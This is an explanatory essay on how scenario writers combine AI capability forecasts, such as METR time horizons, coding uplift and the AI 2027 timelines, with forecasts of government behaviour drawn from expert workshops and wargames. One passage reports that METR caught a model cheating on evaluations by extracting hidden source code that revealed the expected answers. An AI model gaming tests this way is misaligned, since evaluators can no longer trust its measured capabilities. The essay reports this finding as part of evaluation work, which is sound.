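# Combining forecasts of AI capability with forecasts of state behaviour in scenarios

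## What is being combined, and why the two halves differ

A scenario about advanced AI describes a course of future events in which AI systems grow more capable and people, companies and governments respond. Researchers, think tanks and government offices write such scenarios to test plans, to make vague expectations concrete, and sometimes to predict. Nearly all scenarios combine claims about the technology, such as how fast AI systems improve and how much human work they take over, with claims about states, such as whether governments race, regulate, steal, bargain or do nothing. The evidence for the two kinds of claim differs in quality, but anyone who wants a single story or probability has to combine them.

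AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, includes a forecast of state behaviour and a forecast of AI capability set a few weeks apart in its story. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever holds them can run it.) In March 2027, OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, becomes a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, faster and more cheaply. By September, a further model is better than any human at AI research. As of October 2026, all of these dates are still in the future.

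The March date draws on a measured trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On coding tasks, that horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024, and about every four months after that, according to the METR figures in AI 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extended the trend, estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, and ran a simulation. Lifland's median arrival date was 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. The interval is very wide, but critics can at least argue for a different value for each input.

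The forecast of the theft rests on less evidence. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, drew partly on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops, who largely agreed on whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. To estimate how many employees at a leading company leak to the other side, he started from 0.5%, roughly the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. This is some evidence, but a poll about the years to 2030 does not support a specific month such as February 2027, and the Manhattan Project is only one case. The month comes from the plot. China's leaders expect to get a single chance, so they weigh stealing Agent-1 now against waiting for something better while OpenBrain's security tightens, and they act when they see what Agent-2 can do. If Agent-2 arrived a year later, the theft would also happen later,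 or not at all.

Capability forecasts also rest partly on guesswork. In a comment under *AI 2027* on the Alignment Forum, one of its authors explained that they had formed their views and nearly finished writing before METR published its graph, so their dates did not come from the graph. Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer in December 2025 that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. *AI 2027* also uses straight-line extrapolation only to the end of 2026. After that, AI systems in the scenario speed up AI research, and how far progress rises above the trend is an estimate. Still, METR's next result can be checked against the trend line, whereas nobody publishes a comparable measure of a government's willingness to steal.

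### Terms

A *forecast* is a claim about the future that carries a probability, or that events can show to be right or wrong. A scenario need not be a forecast. *AI 2027* is both, since it aims for predictive accuracy and readers are expected to score it. *AI 2040*, published by the same group, the AI Futures Project, in July 2026, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". It does contain a *conditional forecast*, which predicts one thing on the assumption that another has happened. The forecast is that superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, and in 2040 with it.

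The *technical half* of a scenario projects AI capability and the automation of work. A *capability path* is a dated projection of what AI systems can do. The *political half* covers what governments do. This division is an old one in the literature. According to Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, a paper by Hua and Belfield on EU competition law sorted its variables the same way. One group covered the inputs, speed and capability of AI development, and the other covered how many companies or states are developing AI and whether they compete or cooperate.

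### Why states are harder to forecast than trends

A forecaster normally begins by counting how often something has happened in similar cases. Convergence Analysis points out that many questions about AI risk have no clear set of similar cases to count. This makes AI capability hard to forecast, but state behaviour is harder still, because no state has ever had to decide what to do about a machine that can carry out AI research. The forecaster has to rely on analogies, such as nuclear weapons and past arms treaties, and judge which one fits before drawing conclusions from it.

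In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview for jasmi.news, the journalist Jasmine Sun remarked to Kokotajlo that his team had detailed forecasts of computing power and timelines but no comparable political forecast. He replied that they had asked think-tank staff, congressional staffers and AI policy people how politics was developing, and that "nobody knows". So they used their best guess, which for the 2028 election was a win for Vice President Vance. An earlier draft of the scenario had SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, passing. The bill did not become law, and the published version has essentially no meaningful regulation of AI.

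The two halves also differ in how many people shape the outcome. Thousands of researchers, engineers and investors contribute to a capability trend, and when one laboratory's training run disappoints, another's may succeed. If *n* contributors of equal size were independent, the relative uncertainty in their total would shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a hundred of them would have a tenth of the relative uncertainty of one. Few people make major government decisions, so there is little of this averaging. In AI 2027, China's General Secretary, who had distrusted software companies, commits his country to a national AI push in mid-2026. In February 2027, the American President hears the case for nationalising OpenBrain and declines, on the advice of technology executives. If either man had decided differently, most of the later events in the scenario would need rewriting.

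The independence is a simplification. AI 2027 has one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, still supplying more than 80% of American AI chips in 2027, so a blockade of Taiwan would hit every American laboratory at once. It would also be a case where a few decision-makers in the political half break a trend in the technical half.

Governments also read forecasts, and may act on them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Vance read AI 2027. A warning that China will steal model weights might persuade American officials to pay for better security, which then prevents the theft. A prediction of a race might give both sides a reason to start one. Kokotajlo told Sun that he worries about a version of this among companies, which could cite his scenario to raise money or to excuse cutting corners on safety. He argued that they would find another excuse anyway, and that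 people who see the danger are more likely to avoid it. Investors and engineers also react to forecasts, but it takes many of them to shift a doubling time, whereas a president can change a policy by signing an order. This makes the political half hard to score afterwards, because if the theft never happens, the forecast may have been wrong or it may have helped prevent the theft.

### The arithmetic of joining them

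However a writer combines the halves, the probability of getting both right obeys one identity:

P(path and behaviour) = P(path) × P(behaviour given path)

Here "path" is a capability path and "behaviour" is what states do. The second factor on the right is a conditional forecast. Replacing it with the plain probability of the behaviour is legitimate only if path and behaviour are independent, meaning that learning the path would not change one's expectations of governments.

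An invented example shows how much assuming independence can change the result. Suppose fast progress has a probability of 0.3 and a race between states has a probability of 0.5. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. But fast progress would probably alarm governments. If P(race given fast) is 0.8, the joint probability is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. For the overall probability of a race to stay at 0.5, races under slow progress must account for the other 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26. Slow progress has a probability of 0.7, so P(race given slow) is 0.26 / 0.7, or about 0.37.

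| Outcome | Independent | P(race given fast) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, race | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Fast progress, no race | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Slow progress, race | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Slow progress, no race | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The biggest proportional change is in the row for fast progress without a race, where the probability falls from 0.15 to 0.06. Someone designing a treaty for a world of fast progress would care most about that row, and assuming independence makes its probability two and a half times too high.

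The identity does not show which way the influence runs, because multiplying P(race) by P(fast given race), 0.5 × 0.48, also gives 0.24. States might race because progress is fast, or progress might be fast because racing states put money and chips into it. Both could easily be true.

The first factor may also contain a political assumption, which is easier to miss. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, for example, assumes no government slowdown, so it gives P(path given no slowdown). Suppose the 0.3 above were a number of this kind, that governments impose a slowdown with probability 0.2, and that a slowdown rules out fast progress. Then P(fast) is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 rather than 0.3, and the joint probability drops from 0.24 to about 0.19. Lifland and Jurkovic also give a separate "all-things-considered" estimate, which adjusts by judgement for geopolitics and other outside factors. Lifland's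 median on that estimate was 2030, compared with 2027 and 2028 from his two models. Anyone using a date from their work needs to know which kind of estimate it is.

A full storyline multiplies many such factors, which is why Kokotajlo calls the chance of AI 2027 happening exactly as written extremely small.

### What separation gains and loses

Keeping the two halves separate lets people check and replace one without redoing the other. In May 2025, a month after AI 2027 was published, Lifland revised his time-horizon model in response to criticism, and its median moved from 2027 to 2029. The AI Futures Project now revises its timelines regularly, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter ones based on better evidence. None of these revisions required anyone to revisit the forecast of Chinese espionage. Similarly, a specialist on Chinese politics can dispute the General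 Secretary's conversion without knowing how to extrapolate a benchmark. Kokotajlo encourages people to keep the technical work in AI 2027 and write their own branch from wherever they disagree.

The drawback is that a replaced half may be inconsistent with the half left in place. In the invented example, if new evidence raises P(fast) from 0.3 to 0.5 and the two conditional probabilities stay the same, P(race) must rise from 0.5 to about 0.59, even though nobody has learned anything new about governments. A forecaster who updates P(fast) but leaves P(race) at 0.5 now has inconsistent forecasts.

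In a real scenario, a wrong capability date can lead to wrong political circumstances as well as a wrong number. If the superhuman coder comes in 2029, the theft may happen under a different American president and meet different defences. Politics also affects technology. In AI 2027, China nationalises AI research and puts almost half of its AI computing power to work for a single collective, and the theft then gives that collective a model it could not have built. A technical forecast that holds politics fixed cannot include these two state decisions, which both change the capability path.

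### Where the practice comes from

Scenario planning is much older than AI forecasting. After the Second World War, Herman Kahn and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close military ties, wrote scenarios of nuclear war, a subject with almost no record to extrapolate from. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought the method into business around 1970. Convergence Analysis describes scenario planning as testing a strategy against several plausible futures instead of relying on one prediction. The group recommends it for AI partly because forecasting has done poorly there. It cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which, by one analysis, the forecasters only narrowly beat chance, and another in which experts and skilled forecasters debated AI risk for months without converging.

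The dated, year-by-year AI scenario has a more recent source. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, invited people to write plausible future histories and criticise each other's. One of his sample objections was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" His own contribution grew into *What 2026 looks like*, published that August. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and repeated the process, so each year is in effect a forecast conditional on the years before it. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed the essay with him and found much of it accurate, including the arrival of useful AI assistants. Astral Codex Ten's earlier *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, notes some misses, including that American limits on chip exports to China came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, as predicted,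 and that the expected rise in AI propaganda did not appear. AI 2027 used the same step-by-step method, with far more research behind the technical half.

Writers now combine forecasts of AI capability and state behaviour in three main ways: by crossing technical and political assumptions in a grid, by writing one storyline in which capability and state behaviour affect each other, or by assuming what states will do and predicting the consequences.

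## Projecting AI capability and the automation of work

All three methods need a capability path. To build one, forecasters project the inputs to AI development and relate them to a measure of what AI systems can do. They then choose a milestone and estimate when AI will reach it, allowing for AI systems speeding up the research. Economists can then ask what that timing would mean for jobs and output.

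### Inputs and a measured trend

The main inputs to AI capability are chips, better algorithms and the money that pays for both. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, summarised the trends as of early 2025 for its own AI scenarios. The computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. Algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, so a developer needed only a third of the computing power for the same result. Forecasters multiply the two to get *effective compute*. A company with 4.5 times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient can train as if it had 13.5 times the computing power. Sustaining this growth is expensive. Four American companies spent nearly €150 billion on AI infrastructure in the first three quarters of 2024.

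Effective compute measures what goes into a model, so forecasters also need a measure of what the model can do. Many use the time horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR tests each model on over a hundred software tasks and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, or 80% of the time. A 50% horizon of 12 hours means the model has even odds of completing a task that takes an expert 12 hours, not that it can work unsupervised for 12 hours.

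If the horizon doubles every *D* months, its value after *t* months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the starting horizon. The time needed to reach a target H* is

t = D × log₂(H* / H₀)

The two values used here for *D* are the doubling times that AI 2027 quoted. One is seven months, which CFG also used, and the other is four months, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives. The starting point is Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic released in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports METR's estimate of its 50% horizon as about 12 hours. If the target is a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double log₂(2,000/12) times, or about 7.4 times. This takes 29.5 months at four months per doubling, ending in July 2028, and almost 52 months at seven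 months per doubling, ending in May 2030.

The starting value is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the same calculation from each end gives these dates for a one-year horizon:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | December 2028 | February 2031 |
| 12 hours | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| 66 hours | September 2027 | December 2028 |

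The lowest starting value with the fast trend gives the same month as the highest starting value with the slow trend, so an observer in 2026 could be badly wrong about both the starting value and the trend and still get the date right.

In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, extrapolated to the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, half her median, and she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, though, because METR's suite had few very long tasks, and the times humans would need for those were often guesses.

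Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. This weakness is a serious problem for extrapolations to automated AI research, because deciding what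 is worth testing is a large part of research.

### Choosing a milestone

The AI Futures Project forecasts when there will be an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It chose this milestone because a time horizon of one working year is a round number that may not mark any particular change. The project's original model used the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require. By August 2026 the team considered this method weak. Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough for an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the last, and their assumption about this can change the forecast date considerably.

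The team now gives most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, ending in May 2028. The full simulation can give a different date because its doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the coding.

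All three inputs are disputed. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, reported an average uplift of 4. If Kokotajlo's other numbers are kept, a starting uplift of 1.04 moves the forecast for the automated coder to spring 2030, and one of 4 moves it to September 2027. The doubling time is also uncertain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies doubling about every two months. The team corrected this to about three and a half months because the latest model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who had the impression that growth was slower.

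The third method relates the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster extends that relationship and guesses what a company's revenue would be when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is the least direct of the three measures because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

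The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement deserves some weight, but less than if separate teams had used one method each, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

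### When AI speeds up AI research

An extrapolation from past progress assumes that the people and tools behind it keep improving at the usual rate. If AI systems start doing much of the research, better models help to produce better algorithms, which produce better models sooner. The AI Futures Project simulates this loop. The August version of its simulation added the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms. This makes a very fast takeoff, the period from the automated coder to far more capable AI, less likely. Brendan Halstead, a team member, also adjusted the simulated takeoffs by hand. He set a minimum length of six months for a quarter of them, because some research steps have to happen one after another. He set a maximum of two, five or ten years for many others, to allow for AI speeding up chip production.

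The best outside evidence on whether the loop has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers interviewed employees and studied internal benchmark scores and data on staffing and computing. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that they tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. It also gives reasons for caution. The 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies'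 models are included. Much of the evidence also involves tasks with clear answers.

Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure describes the latest model, while the 1.9 covers a whole year, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is a reason not to convert a productivity claim directly into a speed of progress. Staff may be overestimating their productivity, and experiments still take time and chips however fast people write the code.

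People have drawn opposite conclusions from the autumn's evidence. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, where AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, countered that AI does far worse on real research work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. He relied largely on company data such as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimated how often agents completed the company's own research tasks:

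| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam is right about the level of capability. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for a public model in February. But the table gives less support to his claim about the rate of change. Agents completed four-to-eight-hour tasks more often in October than they completed two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so at that modest success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's own work more than doubled in seven months. Naam's claim of much slower growth is about the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, which matters more to a company hoping to leave the work unsupervised.

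### The dates people give

As of 24 November 2026, the AI Futures Project's latest published timelines were from August. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo mostly accepted his model's output. He noted that if events continued at 75% of the pace in AI 2027, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Lifland moved his dates later to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

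Other groups give later dates, mostly for other milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, collects several of these forecasts. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder, with progress as fast as feasible | 60% by January 2030 |
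| Metaculus, a forecasting site, early 2026, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI by the site's own criteria | Median about 2033 |
| AI researchers, 2023, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023, in Sarma and colleagues | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

The last two rows come from the same survey, so the 69-year gap between them shows how much the wording of a question can change the answer. Differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Forecasts from every method they reviewed had shifted to earlier dates, with the Metaculus forecast moving from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033. They consider this shift a meaningful signal but note that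 nobody yet has a track record of predicting AGI.

### From capability to the economy

A company could have an automated coder for months before anyone outside noticed, so Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. *Capability existence* begins when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* begins when widely used products or ways of working include it. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become measurable and large. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

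The delays between stages are hard to estimate. American factories took two to four decades to get sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and very capable AI might help with its own adoption. A scenario that goes straight from a capability date to mass unemployment assumes that both delays are short.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, turn such assumptions into numbers. A scenario in their model is a path to 2030 for five quantities:

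- the share of tasks that AI affects
- how widely people use it for those tasks
- the productivity gain on each task
- how much of that use automates the work instead of helping a worker do it
- how many new tasks for people appear for each one automated

Two more numbers describe how smoothly the labour market adjusts. The model then calculates GDP, wages, unemployment, movement between occupations, and workers' share of income.

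One equation does much to limit the effect of AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks complement each other, as the parts of a production line do, so cheap output from one is of limited use without the rest. In their model the share of total spending that goes to a task is

share = ω × (c/P)^(1−σ)

where ω is the task's original share, c is its cost relative to the starting point, P is the general price level, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. They set σ at 0.5. Suppose AI cuts the cost of reviewing a contract to a quarter while P stays the same. The share of spending on contract review then falls by half, since 0.25^0.5 is 0.5. Spending shifts towards whatever AI has not made cheap, and further savings on contracts matter less and less.

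In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, and in the substantial scenario it is 8.3% higher. In the extreme scenario it is 32% higher, GDP grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five workers in cognitive occupations is unemployed. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so weak effects on employment so far are compatible with any of the three.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios and do not offer them as predictions. The model can therefore be used to estimate what would follow if AI performed almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but not how likely that is. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about their expectations, and the median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario, but this does not show how probable that scenario is.

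Their model also conflicts with the AI Futures Project's on the effects of automated research. In all three of their scenarios, faster innovation adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks. They leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and say their estimate is probably a lower bound. A writer who takes capability dates from the AI Futures Project and growth figures from this model would be combining incompatible accounts of automated research.

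### Where politics hides in the technical numbers

The growth rate of computing power depends on trade policy as well as engineering. American export controls have cut China off from Taiwan's AI chips, and CFG cited a forecast that, as of early 2025, put the chance of China invading Taiwan before 2035 at 30%. If, for example, a supply shock cut the annual growth of computing power from 4.5-fold to twofold while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of 13.5-fold, and a thousandfold increase would take 3.9 years instead of 2.7. The real delay would probably be longer, since researchers also need chips to test new algorithms.

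Forecasts of smooth growth in spending similarly assume that authorities will keep approving the data centres, power stations and grid connections needed to turn money into computing power. Adoption in the economic model also depends partly on law. One of Korinek and colleagues' example tasks is taking a patient's history, and whether AI does this alone will depend on medical regulators as well as engineers.

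Secrecy limits the evidence available to forecasters. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to publish indicators of this kind of acceleration, which would give forecasters better data. If governments classified the work instead, public trends would increasingly describe old models.

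The largest political assumption is about pauses in AI development. In its August update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear about them. Its supplementary materials had implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the team had not thought much about this, and some members had assumed they did not. The forecasts are now conditional on progress "as fast as is technically feasible". The team still publishes "all-things-considered" dates, but these no longer allow for a government slowdown, so comparisons with older dates need care.

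The condition excludes any government intervention to slow AI. Read literally, it also excludes voluntary pauses by companies, which have become a realistic possibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September, and according to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. It is less clear whether the condition excludes a blockade of Taiwan, which would slow AI without being intended to regulate it.

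To get from the conditional forecast to an ordinary one, a forecaster has to add back the chance of a slowdown and its length. Suppose that with probability *s* a slowdown pushes every arrival date back by *d* years. If F(T) is the conditional probability of arrival by date T, then

P(arrival by T) = (1 − s) × F(T) + s × F(T − d)

Halstead's forecast gives a 60% chance of arrival by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. A 25% chance of a five-year political delay lowers the 2035 figure by five percentage points, to 75% (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6). It lowers the 2030 figure by 15 points, to 45% (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0), because a five-year delay rules out arrival by then. A mistake about what governments will do therefore affects forecasts for the next few years the most.

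Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. The AI Futures Project has moved in this direction. Its model now explicitly simulates the leading company's training run, so a user can enter a policy that reduces the computing power available for AI development and see how much the forecast dates change. The model does not estimate the probability that a government will adopt such a policy, the *s* in the formula, so forecasters need another source for it.

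## Estimating what governments will do

Besides the probability of a government slowdown, a scenario needs the probabilities that a state will take over an AI company, steal a model, sign a treaty or attack a rival's data centres. None of these has a trend line to extend, so people estimate them by asking forecasters, watching other people play the role of governments, reasoning from what states want and have done before, and, more recently, having language models play the governments.

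### Asking forecasters

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The workshop's organisers say that earlier probability estimates on the subject had not come from structured methods.

Participants estimated the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire a system called AIR-10, assuming that American developers are the first to build it and do so by the end of 2035. AIR-10 makes leading teams ten times as fast at research on algorithms and new AI designs. A project counts as government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop developing the model and gets the finished model to use as it likes. Strict regulation does not count, and neither does taking a copy of the model once it exists.

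The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see each other's and revise. IDEA does not require them to agree at the end. The organisers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 came. The policy experts had worked in places such as the Department of Defense, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies. The workshop went as follows:

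1. Participants read the definitions in advance. A professional forecaster then trained them in giving probabilities and intervals, and the organisers cleared up unclear cases.
2. Each participant entered a private forecast with reasons.
3. The organisers revealed everyone's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, and participants could revise their own.
4. Participants saw data on who had led 35 past American innovations, and could revise again.
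5. A facilitator led a discussion of their disagreements.
6. Everyone gave a final forecast, and the organisers averaged the eleven.

The average was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Participants also divided the total among five kinds of project:

| Kind of government-led project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% |
| Voluntary contract with one private company | 9% |
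| Single government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalisation partway through the project | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of one private company | 3% |

Participants mostly expected officials to avoid coercion. Four thought the government would not want to pick a winner among the companies, which would favour a consortium. Three said that a serious challenge from China would make a government project more likely. But four expected the government to leave the lead to private companies, and four pointed out that AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organise anything.

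Each participant also gave a 90% interval around their probability, and on average these ran from 11% to 61%. The organisers asked participants to imagine an ideal forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give the range in which that forecaster's probability would probably fall. The average interval therefore means that better information could make a government project look either unlikely or more likely than not.

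The discussion did little to narrow this range. Differences between participants' first forecasts accounted for about 90% of the differences between their final ones, and the average interval for the main question widened slightly, from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. The organisers note that something similar happened in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The disagreement seems to have a deeper cause than differences in what each side knew.

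In the notation used earlier, the 34% estimates P(behaviour given path), where the path is AIR-10 in America by 2035. If the path has a probability of 0.6, the probability of both the path and the behaviour is 0.6 × 0.34, or about 0.2. The 34% can't be used as *s*, the chance of a slowdown, because a government might build AI itself to get it sooner.

The condition also covers a wide range of arrival dates. It is met whether AIR-10 arrives in 2027 or 2035, although participants thought early arrival would make a government project less likely. If early and late arrival are equally probable, and the chance of a government project is 20% with early arrival, then it must be 48% with late arrival for the average to be 34%. Using 34% in a scenario set in 2027 would therefore overestimate the chance, by the participants' own reasoning.

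### The record of political forecasting

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found few signs that expertise made their forecasts more accurate, and simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past did better than the experts. Later forecasting tournaments produced more encouraging results. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* notes that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in such tournaments, predict better than subject specialists over periods of about a year.

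Tournaments can show this because they put many questions to the same people. A common way to score each answer is the Brier score,

score = (p − o)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If AIR-10 arrives in America by 2035 without a government-led project, the forecasters' 28% will score 0.08 and the policy experts' 40% will score 0.16. If a government-led project builds it, the scores will be 0.52 and 0.36. One group will look better in either case, but a single result says very little about who has better judgement. If AIR-10 does not arrive in America by 2035, nobody can score either group.

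Superforecasters' record is a weak reason to lean towards the 28%. The organisers found only one study of their accuracy over longer periods, and it covered variables that change slowly, whereas a crisis could change within weeks whether a government takes over AI development. Support for the Delphi method over years or decades comes from two studies, and IDEA is too new to have a long record. The policy experts know how the Pentagon buys things and how slowly Congress approves money, which is quite important for this question. The 12-point gap between the groups is also small compared with the intervals they gave.

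The wording of the question can matter more than who answers it. When the organisers wrote, Metaculus gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI", which is a different milestone. Both numbers could be reasonable, but a writer would tell a very different story depending on which one they took as the chance that "the government builds it".

### Watching people play governments

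In a tabletop exercise, people play governments and companies, make decisions for them, and learn the results from a facilitator. They are not asked for probabilities. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Three of them ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024.

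The game has four teams, which play America, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team describes up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research capacity among branches of a "technology tree", which sets out what each advance makes possible. Teams commit before they know what the others have chosen, and they can keep some moves secret.

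The facilitator then judges all the moves together. Each team has a budget score and scores for military, cyber and "soft" power. Contests depend partly on these scores, and much of the rest depends on dice rolls. If China's team tries to steal research from Alphabet, for example, the outcome depends on both sides' cyber power and a roll, and the facilitator can tell the players the result in private. The most advanced level of AI in the game is "radically transformative", with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A team that deploys it must roll to find out whether it is safe.

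Gruetzemacher and colleagues identified twelve recurring patterns in the games. Companies usually sided with their home governments. The Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together around one table, although nobody had told them to, while the American government team spent early turns trying to win over American companies. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events across all the games. In quite a few, the trailing side attacked near the end to stop the leader from deploying its AI. In a few games, parties agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one of them secretly broke the agreement. In around a third of the most recent games, chips were the main motive for China's actions towards Taiwan. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, though facilitators offered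 this choice in almost every game.

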